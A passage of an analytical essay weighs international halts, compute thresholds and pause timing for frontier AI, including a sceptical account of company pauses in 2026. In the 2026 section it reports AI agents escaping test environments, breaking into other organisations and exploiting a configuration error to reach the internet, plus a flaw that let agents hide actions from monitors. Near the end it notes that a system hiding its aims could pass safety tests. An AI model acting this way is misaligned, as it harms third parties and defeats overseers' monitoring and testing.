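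The biggest loss of control would come when someone trains a dangerous system. Until then, governments can keep people safe by limiting training. Afterwards they would also have to control what every copy of the system does, which is harder to check and more intrusive. In August 2025, the team judged that existing systems did not obviously speed up AI research enough to require such controls. That judgement is more than a year old, and if it no longer holds, limits on training would come too late to be enough on their own.

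The argument also relies on the fact that people can reverse a halt but not a loss of control. The proposed halt would sacrifice fewer benefits than the one in the worked model, where stopping ended all of them. People could keep using existing systems and developing narrow ones, for example for medicine or self-driving cars.

### What the agreement would require

A halt by one country would achieve little. The team estimates that if American companies stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, a third country would probably take their place within a couple of years. The two governments would therefore form an Executive Council, which other powers could later join, and press the rest of the world to sign. Members could buy AI chips under supervision, and non-members generally could not buy them at all.

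The main limit is on the computing power that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic.

| Computing power used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report their code and data first, use only approved methods, and need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
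| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Developers already train models above the top limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. The team set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because it expects training methods to improve.

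To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster of that size could not easily break the ban. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun the work that owners had declared. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but the team admits that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

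Governments would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, lets developers spread training across unmonitored sites, or improves AI chips. Officials could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to people who report violations. The team estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which makes enforcing the ban more feasible than it sounds. But enforcement is still much harder than counting chips, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI unnoticed.

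The rules for surprise inspections look weak in the most important cases. Any member can ask for one, but the Executive Council must approve it unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, as Scher and colleagues expect both to do anyway.

### How better algorithms weaken the limit

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that, as training methods improve, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. A fixed FLOP limit on training therefore allows more capable systems every year.

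The rate may be much faster for catching up, meaning matching an ability some leading model already has. MIRI's technical team estimated this rate at 16 to 60 times a year in an analysis published in December 2025.

Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10^27 FLOP with the methods available when the agreement starts. I made up that number to illustrate how much the rate matters.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Years until the system fits under the 10^24 ban | Years until it escapes monitoring at 10^22 |
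|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The table assumes that research continues and that nobody lowers the limits. It also probably exaggerates the danger from the faster rates. Developers who are catching up can learn from the leaders, for instance by training on a stronger model's output, but they can't learn from a system that nobody has built. The slower rate is therefore likely to be more accurate for abilities beyond today's best. But copying is another reason to halt early, because the more capable the leading models are when the halt begins, the more others can easily copy afterwards.

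Officials could keep lowering the limits, and in an emergency the head of the agreement's technical body could do so immediately, with the Council's approval needed after thirty days. To stay equally strict, the 10^24 limit would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after one year if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold. If it falls 60-fold, the limit would have to be 1.7 × 10^22, barely above the level where monitoring begins. The size of cluster that escapes inspection would have to shrink too. At the threefold rate, 16 H100s become less than one after three years, and soon after that inspectors would need to monitor home computers. The team is unsure that anyone could do this and thinks it would be wrong to try.

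The research ban matters more than the limit on computing power, which might delay a dangerous system by only a few years if the ban failed. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer, which a limit on training does not prevent. Scher and colleagues think their plan would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but they are less confident about a later start.

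### Enforcing the halt without a war

If a country refused to stop, members would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues describe this as self-defence that may need to be "pre-emptive", but much of it would be preventive, as Levy and Van Evera use the term. Under Scher and colleagues' definitions, officials would assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Yet a training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP might only produce a model like those people used in 2025, so a strike on it would be a response to a danger that could be years away.

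This brings back the problem of preventive war between states. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that the probability of AI causing such a war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one. In a later version, published by the think tank RAND and quoted by Clark, they find that the risk is highest when leaders believe AI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. Their other conditions, such as whether force would work without unacceptable consequences, are close to Levy's.

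A campaign for a halt could make leaders more likely to attack, because it has to persuade them that superintelligence may be close and would change everything. Clark sees this as a trap for anyone who advises governments on AI, since keeping politicians ignorant seems crazy, but helping them understand how powerful AI could become gives them more reason to attack.

The two groups also disagree about where to put data centres. Burdette and Demelash advise countries to spread them out, harden them and build spares, so that an attack would achieve little. Scher and colleagues want the chips in fewer places, partly because other countries could then disable them more easily if their owner broke the agreement. Consolidation makes inspection easier but leaves a country more exposed to attack by its rivals. A government would therefore take a large risk by consolidating its chips before it was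 confident that the other side was doing the same.

MIRI's *Summary* answers that even without an agreement, governments that grasp the threat may use force against anyone building superintelligence. It argues that an agreement would give them alternatives through inspections, a procedure for disputes and an orderly way to withdraw. Under the draft agreement, an attacker would have to name its targets, state the conditions for stopping and give up any claim to territory. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing also raises the risk of war between great powers if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour a race assume.

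Window theory partly supports the agreement. Powell's condition for war depends on how much power shifts in one period, so a halt that both countries could verify would give each less reason to attack the other. But this works only if cheating takes a long time. The chips would still exist, and the team admits that a country determined to build superintelligence might do so quickly, leaving others little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time needed to a decade or more, but people would also lose the existing uses of AI.

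Some security analysts doubt that the first country to build very capable AI would have a decisive advantage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that rival militaries would adapt and that battlefield victories would remain hard to achieve, which weakens the case for preventive attack. RAND's AGI Rideout strategy would lower the risk of war without slowing AI development, by making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing for an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Both address conflict between states. If MIRI is right that AI itself is the main danger, a country could be safe from its rivals and still lose control of its own AI.

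### A halt with no end date

The agreement has no end date. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still use force if it resumed dangerous development.

Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need to have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that these methods would work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. A single project under international monitoring would then proceed cautiously. But the team leaves the details open, and nobody has specified what evidence would be enough. The agreement also requires the Council to be unanimous, so either the United States or China could prolong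 the halt by refusing to end it, perhaps because the freeze suited it better than it suited its rival.

The research ban may prolong the halt. Safety researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models, and under a halt they would have no new models to study unless officials made exceptions. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, even above the 10^24 limit, but it is unclear how freely officials would grant them.

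The team defends a long halt on the grounds that a short one might not be enough. It accepts that five years could reduce the risk substantially, but argues that nobody knows how hard alignment is and that leaders could always end a long halt early. That is a fair reason to avoid setting a short deadline, but a less convincing one for leaving the exit vague. A long halt has drawbacks of its own, including delays to medical research, and governments may not sign an agreement that they cannot see how to end.

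### How sure people would need to be

MIRI thinks that catastrophe is the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods, but most experts are less pessimistic. Scher and colleagues therefore base their argument on a 10% chance of extinction, which they say many experts would accept. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. They note that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

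A 10% risk of catastrophe is a strong reason to halt AI development at some point, but whether to halt today depends on how much risk waiting would add. Suppose that development without a halt has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A halt now would have an 80% chance of preventing that catastrophe, and a halt in two years would have a 60% chance, because chips and know-how would have spread. Waiting then adds 2 percentage points of risk in exchange for two more years of benefits. It is worthwhile only if catastrophe would be less bad than losing 100 years of those benefits. If the original risk is 50%, the figure falls to 20 years.

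Many people would consider extinction far worse than losing a century of AI's benefits, so on these numbers the case for an early halt does not need high confidence in catastrophe. It depends much more on how quickly a halt becomes less effective. If a halt in two years would still have a 79% chance of working, waiting would add only 0.1 percentage points of risk, and halting now would be worthwhile only if extinction were worse than losing 2,000 years of AI's benefits. Someone who counts every future generation might still want to halt at once, but that reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice to avoid almost any small risk of extinction.

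There is fairly good evidence that a halt gets harder with time, since chips are spreading and training is getting cheaper. How fast this happens is uncertain, as the gap between 3 and 60 times a year shows. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reviewed the case for slowing AI and found empirical support for rapid progress towards automating AI research. It found much less certainty about how far that would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It favours some preparation now but says governments should not decide lightly to slow progress.

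Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the full agreement. The first steps they propose are preparations, such as tracking chips, setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials and developing ways to verify limits on training. People who want to halt now and people who want to wait could both support those steps, but they would still disagree about whether governments can safely do no more than prepare until tests show greater danger.

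## The case for acting at thresholds agreed in advance

People who would rather prepare than halt need some assurance that a halt will come when it is due. The usual proposal is to agree in advance on triggers and on what a developer must do when one is met, and to let development continue until then.

### Why wait for a trigger

Acting at thresholds agreed in advance lets people keep the benefits of AI until they have a specific reason to give them up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that continuing need not be reckless. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, a halt today would stop careful projects along with careless ones,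 before anyone knew which systems were dangerous. It would also delay the systems that might be the best defence against badly built ones.

The main disagreement with MIRI's team is about whether a warning will come before the danger date or after it.

Waiting may also make agreement easier. Few politicians will close an industry because of a forecast, but more might act on a test result they had already accepted as a reason to act.

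A company can also promise to pause more easily while the threshold is distant, when it gives up little by promising and may not know whether it will be ahead or behind on getting there. Once the threshold is close, the company has customers waiting and a rival to worry about, and it can usually find a reason why the promise doesn't apply to its new model. A public promise does not remove those pressures, but employees, journalists and regulators can hold the company to it.

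### From the promises of 2023 to the current frameworks

Anthropic published the first well-known policy of this kind in September 2023. It modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and promised to pause training if a model reached a level before the required safeguards were in place. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical risk in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It promised not to release a model rated high, or further develop one rated critical, unless safeguards lowered the rating.

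Anthropic's pledge to stop development when its safeguards were inadequate lasted about two and a half years. The company dropped it in February 2026 when it rewrote its policy. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new policy relies partly on a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. In February, for example, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to become as good at finding holes in its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. That work is useful, but the old pledge required the company to stop if a safeguard was missing, and missing a target date carries no such requirement.

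Anthropic also seems to see a gap here. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic recognises in its October roadmap that rules about releasing dangerous models may need a companion policy on how fast research should go.

OpenAI still uses its risk levels. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet that definition. At this level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, not only before release. Astra went on sale within days of the announcement, because the Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not forbid release.

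Since the summer, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says an internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. So the company writes the tests, judges the results and decides what follows, though its board can intervene.

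### A threshold for everyone

Other proposals would not leave it to the companies to decide when a threshold has been reached. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a threshold to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, a period of months or a few years in which AI speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. A panel of experts would decide when the world had crossed it, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics as guidelines.

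Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when AI reached an agreed threshold, and to hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police, and the rights of digital minds. Forethought expects politicians to find it easier to act on a single, announced starting point than on a gradual acceleration, and thinks delegates could use more capable AI to help them deliberate.

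Forethought's note answers several objections. A front-runner might prefer to keep going, but a pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it. A very fast explosion might be over before delegates arrived, so governments could agree that the pause would start automatically. If the leader is only a few months ahead, even a one-month pause may be too long, and Forethought accepts that the plan could then fail. The note does not discuss the opposite problem, raised in a reader's comment, that people might wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect dangers that build up slowly.

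The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses a milestone called the Automated Coder as its trigger. A company reaches it when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The team's median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The team is confident that the government should slow development aggressively by then, but divided over whether to start today.

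The simplest measure is a temporary pause, enforced by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A longer-lasting version would reserve perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, whose results the companies would have to publish. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but publication would remove most of the reason to pass off one as the other, because competitors would share the gains. A third option would let companies use AI for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier.

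The group also explains that waiting for the milestone is risky, because the government may change its mind before then, or experts may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones. This is a good argument for practising early, and the whole group supports testing moderate limits now.

### What makes a pause useful

Whoever sets the trigger must also decide how long the pause should last and what people should do during it. Gan works this out for a government that promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and not to let any stage of AI development arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot overtake it.

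In his model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. During the pause, the company moves the computing power it was using to improve its models into safety research. Afterwards it follows the same development path as before, only later. The pause keeps both promises if it passes three tests:

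1. It begins before the danger breaks the ceiling, and the models already running stay below the ceiling while it lasts.
2. It lasts long enough for safety research to bring every later stage of development below the ceiling.
3. It ends within the developer's lead over its rival.

Gan applies these tests to the AI Futures Project's 18-month example, which runs from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. In the version below, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, but half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models.

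| Highest monthly chance of catastrophe allowed | When a useful 12-month pause can begin |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Never |
| About 14% | Between months 13.5 and 15.8 |
| About 26% | From month 8.5 |
| About 39% | Any time before month 17.2 |

Even if a government accepted a 14% chance of catastrophe every month, which is hard to imagine, it would have little more than two months in which to start a pause. If it started earlier, researchers would learn too little and too much of what they learned would go out of date, and if it started later, the risk would already exceed that limit. Under Gan's formula for capability growth, this period runs from about 38% to 58% of the way between the two milestones. With a response lag of six months, officials would have to order the pause when AI was only 13% to 20% of the way and seemed to be progressing slowly.

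Even an immediate pause would have to last almost three years to meet the 5% ceiling. If safety research stays equally productive and its results keep their value, the pause would have to last 17 months, which is still longer than the lead.

Gan does find a plan that keeps the 5% ceiling in this second, more favourable case. The company spends a year on safety research alone, by which time its computing power has quadrupled. It can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8% or less, as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's central estimate. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and a company seems unlikely to volunteer for that.

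The model assumes that the company obeys, that officials can measure the monthly danger, and that computing power keeps growing during the pause. The largest unknown is how much danger a given amount of safety research avoids, which nobody has measured. The numbers come from one group's example, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. He finds that lowering the overall risk doesn't change which promises a government can keep, provided the ceiling is lowered in proportion.

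People also have to learn something during a pause. In the same example, a 12-month pause in which nobody learns anything makes catastrophe more likely if it starts after month 12.8, because a dangerous model stays in use throughout.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a halt. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one interpretation, that pausing means stepping on the brakes while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Some signatories wanted more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming intelligence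 explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said developers must coordinate to slow down.

By then OpenAI had already paused some research projects. In July its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately froze the projects, then restarted them one at a time under tighter controls.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a larger pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company had stopped frontier training and was moving resources into safety. Some training of Astra had stopped for more than two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold. Chief executive Sam Altman said that no single event had led to the pause, according to 杨's Chinese news report, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. Researchers had seen abilities grow faster than they expected and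 had found varying degrees of misalignment.

A written trigger applied here, at least in part. OpenAI thought that Astra might have reached the Critical level, at which its framework requires safeguards during development. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that some of the new protections went beyond the framework, and the company began rewriting it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. The company made its rules stricter, but it did this just as a model was reaching the threshold, and nothing would have stopped it from loosening them instead.

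Anthropic also paused some work that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The company did not make these pauses under the pledge it had dropped in February.

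OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped both training its most capable models and running them internally. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

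An incident, not a test score, set off this pause, and OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the patches.

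In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse on safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI later described this as holding a model back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This comes closest to the theory, since the company withheld a model after seeing poor test results. But there was no public rule for which results would block a release. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

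Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He called for independent evaluators with the same access as employees, for democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China on safety while keeping limits on chip exports. Anthropic has committed to the first of these and has begun working with such evaluators.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, delaying the start of training for its next model from November to January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and adopted a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research later models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports Amodei's statement that no safety problem had caused the delay. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of safety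 than it had reached. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects are continuing, while dozens of engineers have moved to safety and security work and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

So far, companies have paused more often than their written triggers required. Supporters of thresholds could say that this shows real willingness to stop, and a sceptic could say that the thresholds made little difference. Neither conclusion is very secure, because none of the pauses was expensive enough to test a company's resolve. The longest pause of known length was six weeks, about an eighth of the year in Gan's calculations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news,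 so investors do not seem to have seen it as much of a sacrifice.

### When rivals are close

Critics of thresholds expect a company to abandon its trigger when a competitor is close behind. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer to pause together. The invented payoffs below illustrate this for one company.

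| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, the company gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Both companies therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. A promise to pause does not change this unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

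Anthropic's February rewrite fits this pattern. A company that will pause only when it has a significant lead won't pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI complains of the same pressure. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises an essay in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say that the September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards.

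Anthropic's answer to competition has been what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead in this way, which makes others race too, and he considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. The September pledge on evaluators is some evidence for Amodei's view, since Altman promised to match it, but letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping work for months.

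The better reply is to put the threshold into law. In the example, any penalty worth more than 1 makes pausing the better choice whether or not the rival pauses. Amodei now argues that voluntary steps are not enough and that only legislation can make every company comply. He wants companies to assess risks before they train a model, use it internally or release it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could block the release of a dangerous one. He also proposes evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of progress.

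A law would also help with Gan's third test. The year of delay in his calculations is the United States' lead over its closest rival. A company that pauses alone has only its lead over its nearest competitor, which may be a few weeks, and a few weeks of safety research are unlikely to pass the second test. If every American company had to pause at the same threshold, each could use something closer to the full year.

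Companies would still need a common way to measure how capable a model is. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and stresses that it will be hard to get every developer to agree on one. In November Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to pass a shared limit until they can monitor their models better. One of his measures is perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they would be.

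Perplexity is an objective measure, but it is not yet a good trigger for action. Companies use different data, so their scores are not comparable, and later stages of training can make a model much more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity results over time, which would at least let outsiders see when its models are approaching a threshold.

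American law cannot bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project would have the United States slow down anyway, partly because China might follow, and partly because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and would have less to copy. If China were about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again. This is sensible up to a point, but it applies Anthropic's February condition to a whole country, and the government would lift its limits just when a close race made them most necessary.

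## The case for moving fast and pausing briefly at the end

The worked model treated the benefits of AI as a fixed amount lost each month after a halt. But for someone who is 85 or has advanced cancer, a delay of a few years could mean missing a cure. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing if its launch went well, so a delay has to be weighed against the deaths that happen during it. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, because people are already dying without superintelligence.

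His tentative advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. He does not define AGI precisely or say where it ends and superintelligence begins, because his argument does not depend on either point.

The analysis is deliberately limited to the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. It also sets aside stranger questions, such as whether digital minds have moral status or whether the world is a simulation.

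### Whether to launch at all

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. He also assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, compared with 40 if it is never launched. Launching therefore gives more expected years of life if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

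In the general version, m0 is the yearly chance of dying before AGI and m1 the chance after a successful launch, while q0 and q1 measure the quality of life before and after. Launching at once is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The highest acceptable risk is much lower if superintelligence benefits people less. If it raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

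The 97% figure compares launching today with never launching, so it does not show that launching today is the best choice. It also assumes that 1,400 years of life are exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, and his later models allow for this reluctance.

### When to launch

Waiting can be better than launching now if safety research is reducing the risk. Suppose that launching today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait. Dying during the wait deprives someone of a long life only in the half of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so waiting lowers each person's chance of a long life by about 1.2 percentage points. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, from 50% to 45%, the lower risk adds 5 points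 to that chance, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. If research cuts the risk by only a hundredth, it adds half a point, and waiting is a mistake.

Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), where r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
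|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait rises from nothing to more than nine years as progress gets faster, then falls to less than two. An early launch makes sense when progress is slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is fast, because the work is soon done. Long waits make sense mainly when progress is in between and the starting risk is high.

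Even the best launch date in this model leaves people with a high risk of death. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during the 9.4-year wait, and the launch would still carry a 19% risk of killing everyone else. A given person's chance of living to see a successful launch would be 64%, up from 50% with an immediate launch.

Bostrom then refines the example. If people care less about the future, at a discount rate of 3% a year, the wait rises to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years. Adding some aversion to risk raises it to 8.4 years.

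He concludes that the refinements don't overturn the basic result. That is true for moderate risks, but they matter a lot when the risk is high and progress is slow. With all three included, someone who puts the risk at 80% and expects no progress should never launch, and someone who puts it at 99% and expects it to fall by 0.1% a year should wait 335 years. Yudkowsky and Soares hold views close to these, so under the model they have little reason to hurry.

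### Why the pause comes at the end

Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, which slows as researchers solve the easier problems. In half of his scenarios the stages look like this:

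| Stage after AGI exists | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Share of the risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study of the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| Fundamental research | No limit | 2% | Falls very slowly |

A pause removes almost half of the risk in its first 16 months and much less over the next five years. Suppose AGI is five years away, launching today would carry a 50% risk, and safety research cuts that risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The risk is then 39% on arrival, and the best pause is about 16 months, which lowers it to 20%. If launching today carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be about nine months.

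In 12 of the 56 combinations of scenario and starting risk that Bostrom reports, the best choice is to launch as soon as AGI exists. In 32 of the other 44, the best pause ends exactly when one of his stages ends, at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. His recommendation of a short pause therefore mostly reflects his assumption about when progress slows, which nobody has measured.

He also lets decision-makers choose how soon AGI arrives. Suppose it would normally take ten years, with the risk again at 50% today and falling by 5% a year. If they could have AGI immediately, the best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a 26% risk. Letting the ten years pass and then pausing for the same time would reduce the risk to 16% but delay the launch by a decade. Moving fast in this example means accepting ten more percentage points of extinction risk for the sake of people who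 would die in that decade.

Bostrom doubts that anyone can do much to change when AGI arrives, since that depends on technical difficulty and competition. He thinks company leaders or governments may have more choice about the pause.

### Testing before the launch

In a further version, decision-makers no longer know how dangerous the system is. When AGI arrives, the risk of launching it is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, so the first test comes about two months in. A system whose risk is 40% then has a 40% chance of failing the test.

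By the time of the first test, research has brought the average risk down to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Bostrom notes that such tests can identify terrible systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

With testing, the best plan is to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of launching on a fixed date. This can lengthen or shorten the pause. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10% a year until then, testing raises the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. If AGI already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. People do better on average in both scenarios, though the gain is never more than about 4%, partly because the tests are weak and infrequent.

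Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail the tests as often as they should. A system that hid its aims would pass more often, and each pass would make people more confident without making them safer.

### Whose lives count

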